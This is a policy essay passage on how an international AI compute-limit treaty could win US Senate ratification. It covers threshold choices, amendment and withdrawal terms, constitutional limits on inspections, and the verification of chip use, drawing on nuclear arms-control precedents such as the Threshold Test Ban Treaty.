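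MIRI's *Article IV* prohibits "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP". Here 1e24 means 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, and post-training is further training of an existing model. Countries must also report "any training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP" before it starts. Scher and colleagues use the same three figures. Both drafts would require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

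Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft by Scher and colleagues with *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
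| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousand times lower than the loosest, 10²⁷. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had used three times that. The lower limit would therefore require a cut, as SALT II would have required Moscow to scrap launchers, while the higher one is closer to a cap on future growth. The lower limit would probably unite the leading AI companies against the treaty, along with senators whose states host their data centres. The higher limit would keep more of those senators' votes but might lose senators who want the treaty to stop some AI development.

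The safety lost under the higher limit can be roughly estimated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers held to 10²⁴, a thousandth of the higher limit, would need about six years of progress to build what 10²⁷ allows today.

Both drafts define training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This excludes changes to the instructions a user types. But neither draft has a rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so a company might post-train one model repeatedly, keeping each run just below 10²³ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning, a form of post-training, and splitting work across reporting boundaries as ways to get round a compute threshold. Counting all the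 training that a model and its predecessors received would close much of this gap, but it would require more record-keeping.

The definition of AI comes from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Scher and colleagues admit that it may be too broad and could cover a spellchecker. Still, borrowing from a senator's bill is an easy way to make a text look familiar, and a drafter could narrow the definition with a list of exclusions.

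### Exemptions for military and civilian uses

Neither draft exempts the armed forces from the training limits. Scher and colleagues would instead allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This may not satisfy the Armed Services Committee, because the clusters that Scher and colleagues give as examples of what needs monitoring include "every supercomputer", which would cover the machines that American weapons laboratories use to simulate nuclear explosions. Many senators rejected the test ban because they doubted those simulations could replace testing, and they would be unlikely to want Chinese inspectors near the computers.

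A full military exemption would win some of these senators, but China would get one too. Any government that wanted to break the agreement could then move the prohibited training to a military base, and senators who distrust Beijing would see that loophole. A better compromise would keep the training limits for everyone and attach a closed list of sites that get lighter checks, with an equal number on each side. The list has to stay short because those sites would still be the best places to cheat.

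The drafts allow larger training runs for civilian work in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if the agency's director-general considers them safe. Under MIRI's treaty, two thirds of the council must agree to an exemption, while Scher and colleagues' draft lets either the United States or China veto one. Neither draft guarantees an exemption, so a senator from a carmaking state would probably want one written into the treaty. The exemptions also have no upper limit, so a company could train a very large general-purpose model and call it medical. Listing the permitted uses in the text, with a second, higher limit for them, would give industry more certainty and reduce what a company could gain from a false label.

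People could keep using existing AI models, which is the concession that matters most to ordinary users. A senator could tell voters that the treaty wouldn't switch off the systems they rely on. However, the drafts would require operators to power down any chips that inspectors couldn't adequately check.

### Duration and withdrawal

Both drafts would last indefinitely. A country may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard arms control language. But before leaving, it must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the council approves. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, China could veto the destination of American chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other members could sabotage or bomb its AI hardware, and they would have agreed in advance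 not to treat such an attack as a provocation.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond "what we readily find in the historical record". They chose these terms because a country that left with its chips could immediately start a prohibited training run. But Kissinger thought even the test ban's ordinary withdrawal clause would be hard to use, and I expect senators who agree with him to think these terms give no right of withdrawal.

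Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties he surveyed sets out conditions under which its goal is achieved and its limits no longer apply. He graded seven possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit on accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met).

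| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
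| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members write the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for ending the limits, but it is harder to verify than a date. Members could ask a council of experts to judge it, but a government might reject the experts' view. Incidents are easier to count, though someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. A date does not reflect the level of risk, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

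Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members hadn't agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A member could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, but it is hard to imagine two thirds of the Senate accepting an agreement without one.

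A five-year term would appeal to senators like the Republicans who, in 1999, objected more to a permanent ban on nuclear testing than to a pause. Earlier arms control treaties also had limited terms. START I had a term of 15 years and could be extended by five years at a time, while New START had a term of ten years with an option to extend it by up to five. Joe Biden used that option in 2021 without another Senate vote, because senators had approved it as part of the treaty.

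With a fixed term, the limits could lapse when they were needed most. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt might have to last for decades and that five years might not be enough. Under Finke's terms, one member could also end the limits by refusing both the new conditions and the extension. It would help to reverse that default, so that the agreement continued for two more years unless a member gave notice that it objected. With that change, a fixed term seems better than an unlimited one, because presidents have left treaties of unlimited duration, and an unlimited treaty would have no effect if the Senate rejected it.

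### Entry into force

Neither draft has an article on entry into force, although both set deadlines that run from it. The simplest rule would require only the United States and China to ratify. That would reassure senators who fear that the United States will bind itself while China waits.

Each country whose ratification is required can block the treaty, as any of the 44 on the test ban's list can. This is a reason not to add the countries that control the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, which is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but China would never accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one that lets international nuclear inspectors into Taiwan. Both drafts would also generally deny AI chips to countries that stay out, which might persuade others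 to join, as the trade penalties in the chemical weapons treaty did.

The timetable should leave time to pass implementing laws. Within 120 days of entry into force, each country must find its large chip clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. A late implementing law helped put the United States in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and another could put it in breach of this agreement. The agreement could enter into force six months after the last required ratification, or the president could wait to ratify until Congress passes the law. Either delay would give companies time to rush through large training runs, so the two governments should promise to observe the training limit until the agreement takes effect.

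### Keeping the limit up to date

Suppose the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP for five years while algorithms improve threefold each year. By the end, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run with 243 times the computing does today. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the drafts require a report. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computing in about three days.

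Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, but that would raise separate constitutional problems. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude that countries would have to keep renegotiating such thresholds, tightening or loosening them as they learned more.

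If an international body can change the limit, however, a senator may reasonably object that the Senate is consenting to duties it hasn't seen. In both drafts, the director-general can change the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. After that, Scher and colleagues' draft requires the agreement of both the United States and China. MIRI's treaty requires only a majority of the council, so other governments could outvote the United States on what American companies may do.

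The rules for amending the treaty itself are worse for the Senate. In Scher and colleagues' version, an amendment takes effect once the council agrees, so the president's representative could help rewrite the treaty without a Senate vote. MIRI's treaty requires every member to accept an amendment, but one recommended by the council passes unless a member objects within 90 days. The Senate took more than seven months to approve New START, so a president who wanted to give senators a say would have to object just to gain time.

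| Method | Who approves a change | Likely speed | What a sceptical senator gains | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | An international council | Weeks or months | Little, unless the treaty limits the council's power | Small |
| Amendment with consent | Two thirds of the Senate, and the other members | A year or more | A vote on every change | The limit goes stale, and 34 senators can keep it there |
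| Expiry with renewal | The members, and the Senate if renewal needs a new treaty | Every few years | The treaty ends if nobody acts | Every limit may lapse at once |

The Senate has approved treaties that allow technical updates without its further consent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lets its members speed up cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals already on its list, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that binds all members. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. The Senate approved the protocol in 1988 with no votes against. Members of the chemical weapons treaty added the Novichok nerve agents to its annex in 2019, and that change didn't go back to the Senate either. Lowering a compute limit this way may meet more opposition, because it could strand billions of dollars of investment, whereas hardly anyone had a business making Novichok.

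American courts might not enforce such decisions without legislation. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding domestic law. Congress would therefore have to tell an American agency to apply the new limits, which would also give senators a second chance to set boundaries.

I think the best design combines the methods. The parties could make changes within a range the Senate has approved by updating an annex, but they would need an amendment for anything outside that range. The whole agreement would have a fixed term.

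### Rewriting one clause

Under MIRI's training article, the agency's staff "may modify these thresholds, in accordance with the process described in Article III". The article sets no upper or lower bound. A senator would have to read another article to learn who decides, and still couldn't work out how strict the rule might become. A redraft for the version with an American and Chinese council might read:

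> 1. Each Party shall prohibit any training run that uses more than the training limit. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP when this Agreement enters into force.
> 2. The Executive Council may change the limit by consensus, but only within the range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. It shall publish its reasons at least 90 days before a change takes effect.
> 3. If that delay would create a serious security risk, the Director-General may order a lower limit within the range for up to 30 days. Any member of the Council may cancel the order at any time. The Director-General may not repeat it without the Council's approval.
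> 4. Any limit outside the range requires an amendment. An amendment binds a Party only after that Party has approved it under its own constitutional procedures.

Paragraph 1 keeps MIRI's number and puts it where a senator will look for it.

The range in paragraph 2 answers the objection about unknown duties, because the strictest possible rule is now in the text. 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the strictest limit, 10²² FLOP, so the ban could never extend to someone with a gaming computer. The upper end matters to other senators, who fear that a future president and Beijing might quietly loosen the limit until it meant nothing. The 90 days give committees time for a hearing and companies time to change their plans.

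Paragraph 3 keeps the emergency power but makes the American veto explicit. Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto over the agency but leave it unclear whether a member can use it during the 30 days. The same veto would let China cancel an emergency order that the United States wanted.

Paragraph 4 prevents a president from changing the treaty through his representative on the council. The Senate made a similar requirement one of its 28 conditions for approving the chemical weapons treaty, so a drafter may as well include it from the start.

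The drawback of these changes is that the limit could reach the bottom of its range, after which 34 senators could block any further tightening. At a threefold improvement each year, this would take about four years, and two advances as large as the transformer would use up most of the range much sooner. A lower floor would last longer but affect more people, and a vote counter could test that tradeoff on senators before the talks end. The threshold for reporting runs would also need its own range, because it starts at 10²² and the ban's limit would otherwise fall to meet it.

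### Inspections, trade secrets and state law

The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the Constitution, so the Fourth Amendment would limit searches of data centres as it does searches of chemical plants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court ruled that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one for a routine inspection without evidence of a violation, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A search based on suspicion of a crime usually requires more than a neutral plan.

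Scher and colleagues note that federal inspectors already work permanently inside nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. But those businesses are closely regulated, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four industries, including mining and firearms dealing, that it had exempted from the warrant rule for that reason. Congress might license large data centres and make inspection a condition of the licence, but nobody can be sure how the courts would treat this.

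Both drafts require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but an American judge might take longer to approve the search, or refuse. The chemical weapons treaty allows for this by letting governments take account of their constitutional duties on searches and property. Copying that language would help win over civil libertarians and business-minded senators. But it would also let other countries cite their own constitutions to delay inspectors, so the text should require any country that does this to offer some other proof of compliance in the meantime.

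It is harder to defend a clause that requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before any training run above 10²² FLOP, because a Chinese official could stop an American company's lawful project without giving a reason. The clause would still serve most of its safety purpose if both inspectors reported their findings and an American agency decided whether an American run could proceed, subject to appeal in an American court. China would do the same at home, but each side would have to trust the other's agency more.

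The inspectors would see a company's training code and have supervised access to its data. Scher and colleagues forbid inspectors to take data away and promise to protect commercial secrets, but their draft also requires the agency to pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered. An American company could reasonably conclude that its methods would reach the Chinese government. MIRI's treaty is much easier to defend to a legislature on this point, because the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Under that arrangement, however, the United States would have to rely more on the agency's judgement.

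In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. The 1998 law on chemical weapons lets companies sue the United States over secrets lost through an inspection. A similar right for AI companies might reduce their opposition, although the claims could be enormous.

The restrictions on research also raise a free speech problem, because both drafts would forbid people to teach or publish prohibited AI research. In the closest American precedent, the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Leaving research out of the first treaty would avoid that dispute. The compute limit would then become outdated sooner, so the range in the redrafted clause would have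 to be wider.

State law is easier to deal with if Congress acts. The Constitution places treaties above state law, and *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) upheld a federal law that carried out a migratory bird treaty with Britain. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty doesn't automatically become law that state courts must apply. The Court also reads implementing laws narrowly when they reach into local matters. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritants on a rival's door and car. The federal government also can't order state officials to carry out inspections.

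An AI treaty should leave enforcement to federal agencies, and the implementing law should list the state rules it replaces. A sentence allowing stricter domestic laws would reassure senators whose states have passed their own AI rules, without harming safety. It would disappoint companies that hoped the treaty would set a single national standard.

### Does a treaty deserve support before it has a text?

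Some people object that nobody should support an AI treaty until they can read it. The details determine who bears the costs, as the clauses above show, and anyone who promises support before seeing the text is agreeing to whatever terms it ends up containing.

David Manheim, a policy researcher who favours a treaty, replies that this gets the order of negotiation wrong. He argues that governments usually agree on a goal first and settle the rules afterwards, and that they tend to end up with strong treaties when the shared goal is clear. His main example is nuclear weapons, where a common wish to avoid nuclear war led to a series of agreements on testing, proliferation and arsenals. He contrasts this with the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021. Governments agreed that COVID-19 had gone badly but not on what a treaty should achieve, and in his view the result contains almost no real commitments.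 He also thinks that a plan drawn up before the talks can fail because it is too complete, as the American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear weapons did.

Manheim is right about starting negotiations. The talks are meant to produce a text, so it would be odd to demand a finished one first, and critics can already read the MIRI drafts. His argument is weaker for ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war in 1979, but SALT II still ran into trouble over missile tests and launchers. Manheim also says that countries can sign before they have answered every technical question, because many treaties have ways to update their rules. That is true, but a sceptical senator will object to approving a treaty that leaves technical questions to later updates.

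Campaigners would do better to ask senators to support negotiations now and to name the terms that would win or lose their votes. Senators can do both without promising to approve the final agreement. Senator Nunn gave President Carter his terms only after the treaty was signed. If negotiators of an AI agreement heard such terms earlier, they could still put them in the text.

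## What verification would satisfy a sceptical legislature?

Many of the terms senators name will probably concern verification. Because no set of checks catches everything, a study from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, treats how much verification is enough as a political question as well as a technical one. Someone has to decide how much cheating the country could safely fail to detect, and in the United States the Senate has a large say.

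### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s, American officials promised "adequate" verification. A declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, found that officials had relied largely on their experience in the late 1960s when they judged the measures in the 1972 and 1974 agreements adequate. The SALT agreements counted launchers because counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains.

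Reagan's administration asked for "effective" rather than "adequate" verification, which the Heritage Foundation considered stricter because it emphasised on-site inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives the usual definition of effective verification, which is that the United States must be confident it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had described adequate verification similarly in 1979. The definition therefore changed less than the evidence senators expected, which by the late 1980s included inspectors and data exchanges.

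Two documents help senators judge whether a treaty meets the standard. One is the executive's verifiability report. US arms control law requires the secretary of state to tell Congress how far each part of an agreement can be verified, and to report any later serious loss of monitoring ability, such as when the US lost its Iranian bases in 1979. The secretary must also assume that the other side will use every form of concealment that the agreement doesn't expressly prohibit. Drafters can therefore get a more favourable report by expressly banning specific methods of concealment, such as disguising a data centre's cooling equipment. It isn't clear that this law would cover an AI agreement, but senators would probably ask for the same report.

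The intelligence agencies write the other document, a classified estimate of what they could monitor. The administration, not the agencies, judges in its report whether that is enough, and senators judge it again when they vote. The Senate can still approve a treaty despite a weak estimate, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### How the Threshold Test Ban Treaty won 98 votes

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, after only five weeks of negotiation. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above that limit between 1972 and 1976, and the United States at least 13, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

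Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, explains why the limit was hard to check. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. An explosion in hard rock sends out stronger vibrations than the same explosion in soft rock, so the estimate depends on knowing the geology. The negotiators agreed that each side would disclose the yields, locations and surrounding geology of some earlier tests.

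But the two governments would exchange this data only when they ratified the treaty. Newspaper columnists soon published leaked accusations that Moscow was cheating, and scientists couldn't refute them, because the measurements were consistent with yields above or below 150 kilotons. The accusations made ratification less likely, and without ratification Moscow didn't have to share the data that might have resolved them.

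At least some of the suspicion arose because American seismologists allowed too little for the hard rock at the Soviet test site and so overestimated the yields. British seismologists corrected for this better and got lower figures, which the Americans accepted only after years of argument. Ifft still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. The two governments had expected some accidents and had agreed not to treat one or two slight breaches a year as violations.

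In 1986 Reagan proposed fixing the verification first and then discussing further limits on testing, and Gorbachev agreed. The new protocol let each side measure the yield of the other's larger tests at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. The visiting team lowers a cable into a hole near the explosive, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it travels upwards. The team calculates the yield from the speed of the crushing. Each side could use CORRTEX on tests above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, and collect data from three seismic stations on the other's territory.

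The two governments tried CORRTEX before they finished the protocol. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

Five days after the second test, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a formal estimate of whether the United States could monitor the treaty. Boren (1990), who chaired the committee, describes in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* how it made the estimate useful. It asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much Soviet cheating would matter militarily, and the energy secretary what the Soviet Union would have to do to cheat. The intelligence agencies finished the estimate in July 1990, weeks after the president had sent the protocol to the Senate.

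The committee found that the Soviet Union could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it. To go much higher, it would need a "lengthy, costly and risky" secret effort. It might, for example, muffle a 300-kiloton explosion in a giant cavity, but the digging would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and American intelligence might still notice it.

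The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty 98–0 (The Reagan Vision, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*). It approved a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions by the same margin on 25 September 1990 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*). Both entered into force on 11 December.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, credits the joint experiments of 1988 with leading to ratification. But the Cold War was also ending, a Republican was president, and both countries had been observing the limit since 1976, so ratifying the treaty required little new sacrifice. The Senate might have approved it in 1990 with a weaker protocol, but the new measurements gave senators who had believed the accusations a good reason to vote yes.

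### What an inspector could measure in AI

Nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet examine a model and show, to other experts' satisfaction, what harm it might do.

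A compute limit avoids part of this problem because an inspector can count chips and measure electricity. It therefore resembles the 150-kiloton limit more than a ban on superintelligence does.

To enforce a compute limit, governments have to track new chips, monitor known data centres and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that finding hidden sites is the hardest part, and that it gets harder as the limit falls. The table compares the main methods.

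| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Missing or diverted chips | Who owns how many chips, and where | Possible soon |
| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Little beyond what is already visible | Works now |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Customers' electricity records | Works now, but can't single out AI |
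| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips and altered equipment | Layout, hardware and possibly models | Works now, at a limited number of sites |
| Checks on computing | Training on chips declared for other work | Anything from power use to code | Works if the operator cooperates |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Research plans and informants | Could start within a year |

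### Finding the chips

Registers are easier to set up because few companies make advanced chips. Taiwan dominates production of the processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A register could assign each chip an identity number at the factory and track it to a data centre. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 methods, Samar Ansari expects such registers to need engineering work but no new research.

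Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version, with a few dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Registers work less well for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't prove where it is. Another survey, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), suggests that an exporting government could demand some chips back at short notice to check that the buyer still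 has them. It calls this idea novel and relatively invasive.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, without the other country's permission. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have an array of cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

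Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed every one below that size. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from that single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

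Electricity records help narrow the search, but only if power companies cooperate. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. According to Ansari, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training this way. A government could also bypass the power companies by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calculates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which some naval reactors could supply.

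People may reveal a project that satellites cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews, whistleblowers and spies highly feasible within a year. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this view. The Soviet Union joined the treaty in the 1970s and then secretly built a vast germ weapons programme, and Western governments learned its scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. But that was more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk, and a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by talking than an American one.

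### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they can count its chips, look for hidden cables and confirm that idle machines are switched off. Ansari classifies physical inspection as ready to use. But it takes a lot of staff, and inspectors who visit twice a year can't tell what the chips did between visits.

Continuous monitoring would have to distinguish training, which a treaty might limit, from ordinary use of existing models. Programs that analyse power use, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator wasn't trying to fool them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise a prohibited workload as a permitted one. Cheaters have a reason to disguise training inside monitored data centres, because most of the chips are there.

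Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. A meter inside the chip could count its operations directly. The H100 already has counters that record them, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Methods for proving afterwards how a company trained a model also need more research.

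Equipment outside the chip might be ready sooner, because it wouldn't have to wait for new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the operator can't alter the record later. The American and Chinese governments wouldn't have to agree on a processor they both trust, even if each suspects processors made in the other's country. The proposal is still research, and no inspectorate uses it.

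### How many chips would a violation need?

Suppose a government wants to secretly complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the government's chips must average about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real run achieves 40 per cent of this speed, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and the run needs about 3,200 chips. A B200, a newer Nvidia chip, is a little over twice as fast, so the run would need about 1,400 of them. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve either number.

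The same assumptions give the following sizes for other limits, at about one kilowatt per H100.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Yes, unless the government hides it well |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Very likely |

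One of the sites the satellite program missed drew 3.2 megawatts, almost exactly what the run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need. A government willing to let the run last a year could use an even smaller site, with about 800 H100s. It might also spread the work across several buildings, since companies have already trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections between continents.

The published drafts set their bans at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the level chosen determines how much verification is needed. Satellites could provide much of the verification for a limit of 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁴ depends on registers and informants, because a cluster of 320 chips has no distinctive appearance from above. If the million untraced chips were all as fast as H100s, there would be enough for more than 3,000 such clusters.

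### Would detection come in time?

Suppose all the methods together give a 20 per cent chance of discovering a secret training run in any month. The chance of missing it for six months is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent, so the chance of discovering it in that time is about 74 per cent.

The chance of discovering the 90-day run before it finishes is only 49 per cent. If officials need a month to confirm the evidence and respond, they have to discover the run within two months, and the chance falls to 36 per cent. Once the run finishes, the government can copy the model to other computers, and shutting down the original cluster no longer achieves much.

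The calculation also assumes that the chance of finding the site each month is independent of earlier months. But a site that escapes notice in January may escape in February for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the site is so well hidden that nobody will ever find it, and otherwise a 40 per cent chance of finding it each month. The overall chance of finding it in the first month is still 20 per cent, but the chance is much lower in later months.

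| Chance of discovery after | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 20 per cent chance every month | 20% | 36% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| An even chance that the site is undetectable | 20% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 50% |

Senators should ask whether the verification methods fail independently. An informant may reveal a site that satellites can't see, so adding informants could help more than buying better satellite images.

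Whether six months is timely depends on what the violation would achieve. Companies have been training models at about 10²⁵ FLOP since 2023, so a single secret run of that size wouldn't overturn the balance of power today, and discovering it late might be tolerable. A run at 10²⁷ FLOP would matter more, but it would also be easier to find. The difficult case would be a new training method that produced a much more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

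Senators could settle this by asking questions like those the committee asked in 1988. They could ask the Joint Chiefs how large a secret AI project would have to be to threaten the country, and how quickly the country would need to respond. They could ask technical agencies how many chips, people and months such a project would take. An intelligence estimate with those answers would be far more useful than a general statement that AI is hard to monitor.

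### Would China cheat while American companies obeyed?

Michaela Dodge, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, think no verification would be good enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because "Beijing intends to cheat". American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. (A footnote discloses that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the middle section of their article, but this argument comes before it.)

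Sceptics also doubt that AI can be inspected at all, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with nothing for an inspector to see. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the poor Soviet record on arms control as precedents.

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for governments that don't trust each other, so its supporters don't have to appeal to China's good intentions, which would persuade few senators. The agreement leaves room for the United States to use its own intelligence to check compliance. Verification is best judged by comparing what China could do in secret under an agreement with what it could do openly without one. Without an agreement, China can build the largest data centres it can afford. To cheat on one, it would have to keep its project small enough to hide and pay its staff to stay quiet, and it would risk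 losing access to foreign chips if someone talked.

The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems makes inspection more valuable to Washington. Journalists, courts and company filings already reveal a good deal about American data centres, but inspectors in China would learn things that outsiders can't otherwise find out.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about legal briefs and fraudulent emails is a stronger objection to a treaty that bans certain uses of AI than to a compute limit, which restricts how much training a model receives, whatever its purpose.

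Their own proposal also depends on controlling hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, yet they describe how chips get past the existing controls. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the allies can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can use much of the same system to verify an agreement. Smuggling would do more harm under a treaty than under an export ban, however, because it would help China while American companies were holding back.

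This reply will persuade a senator who thinks an unlimited race endangers the United States too, but one who expects the country to win the race safely has little reason to give up its lead, however good the inspections are. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up that lead.

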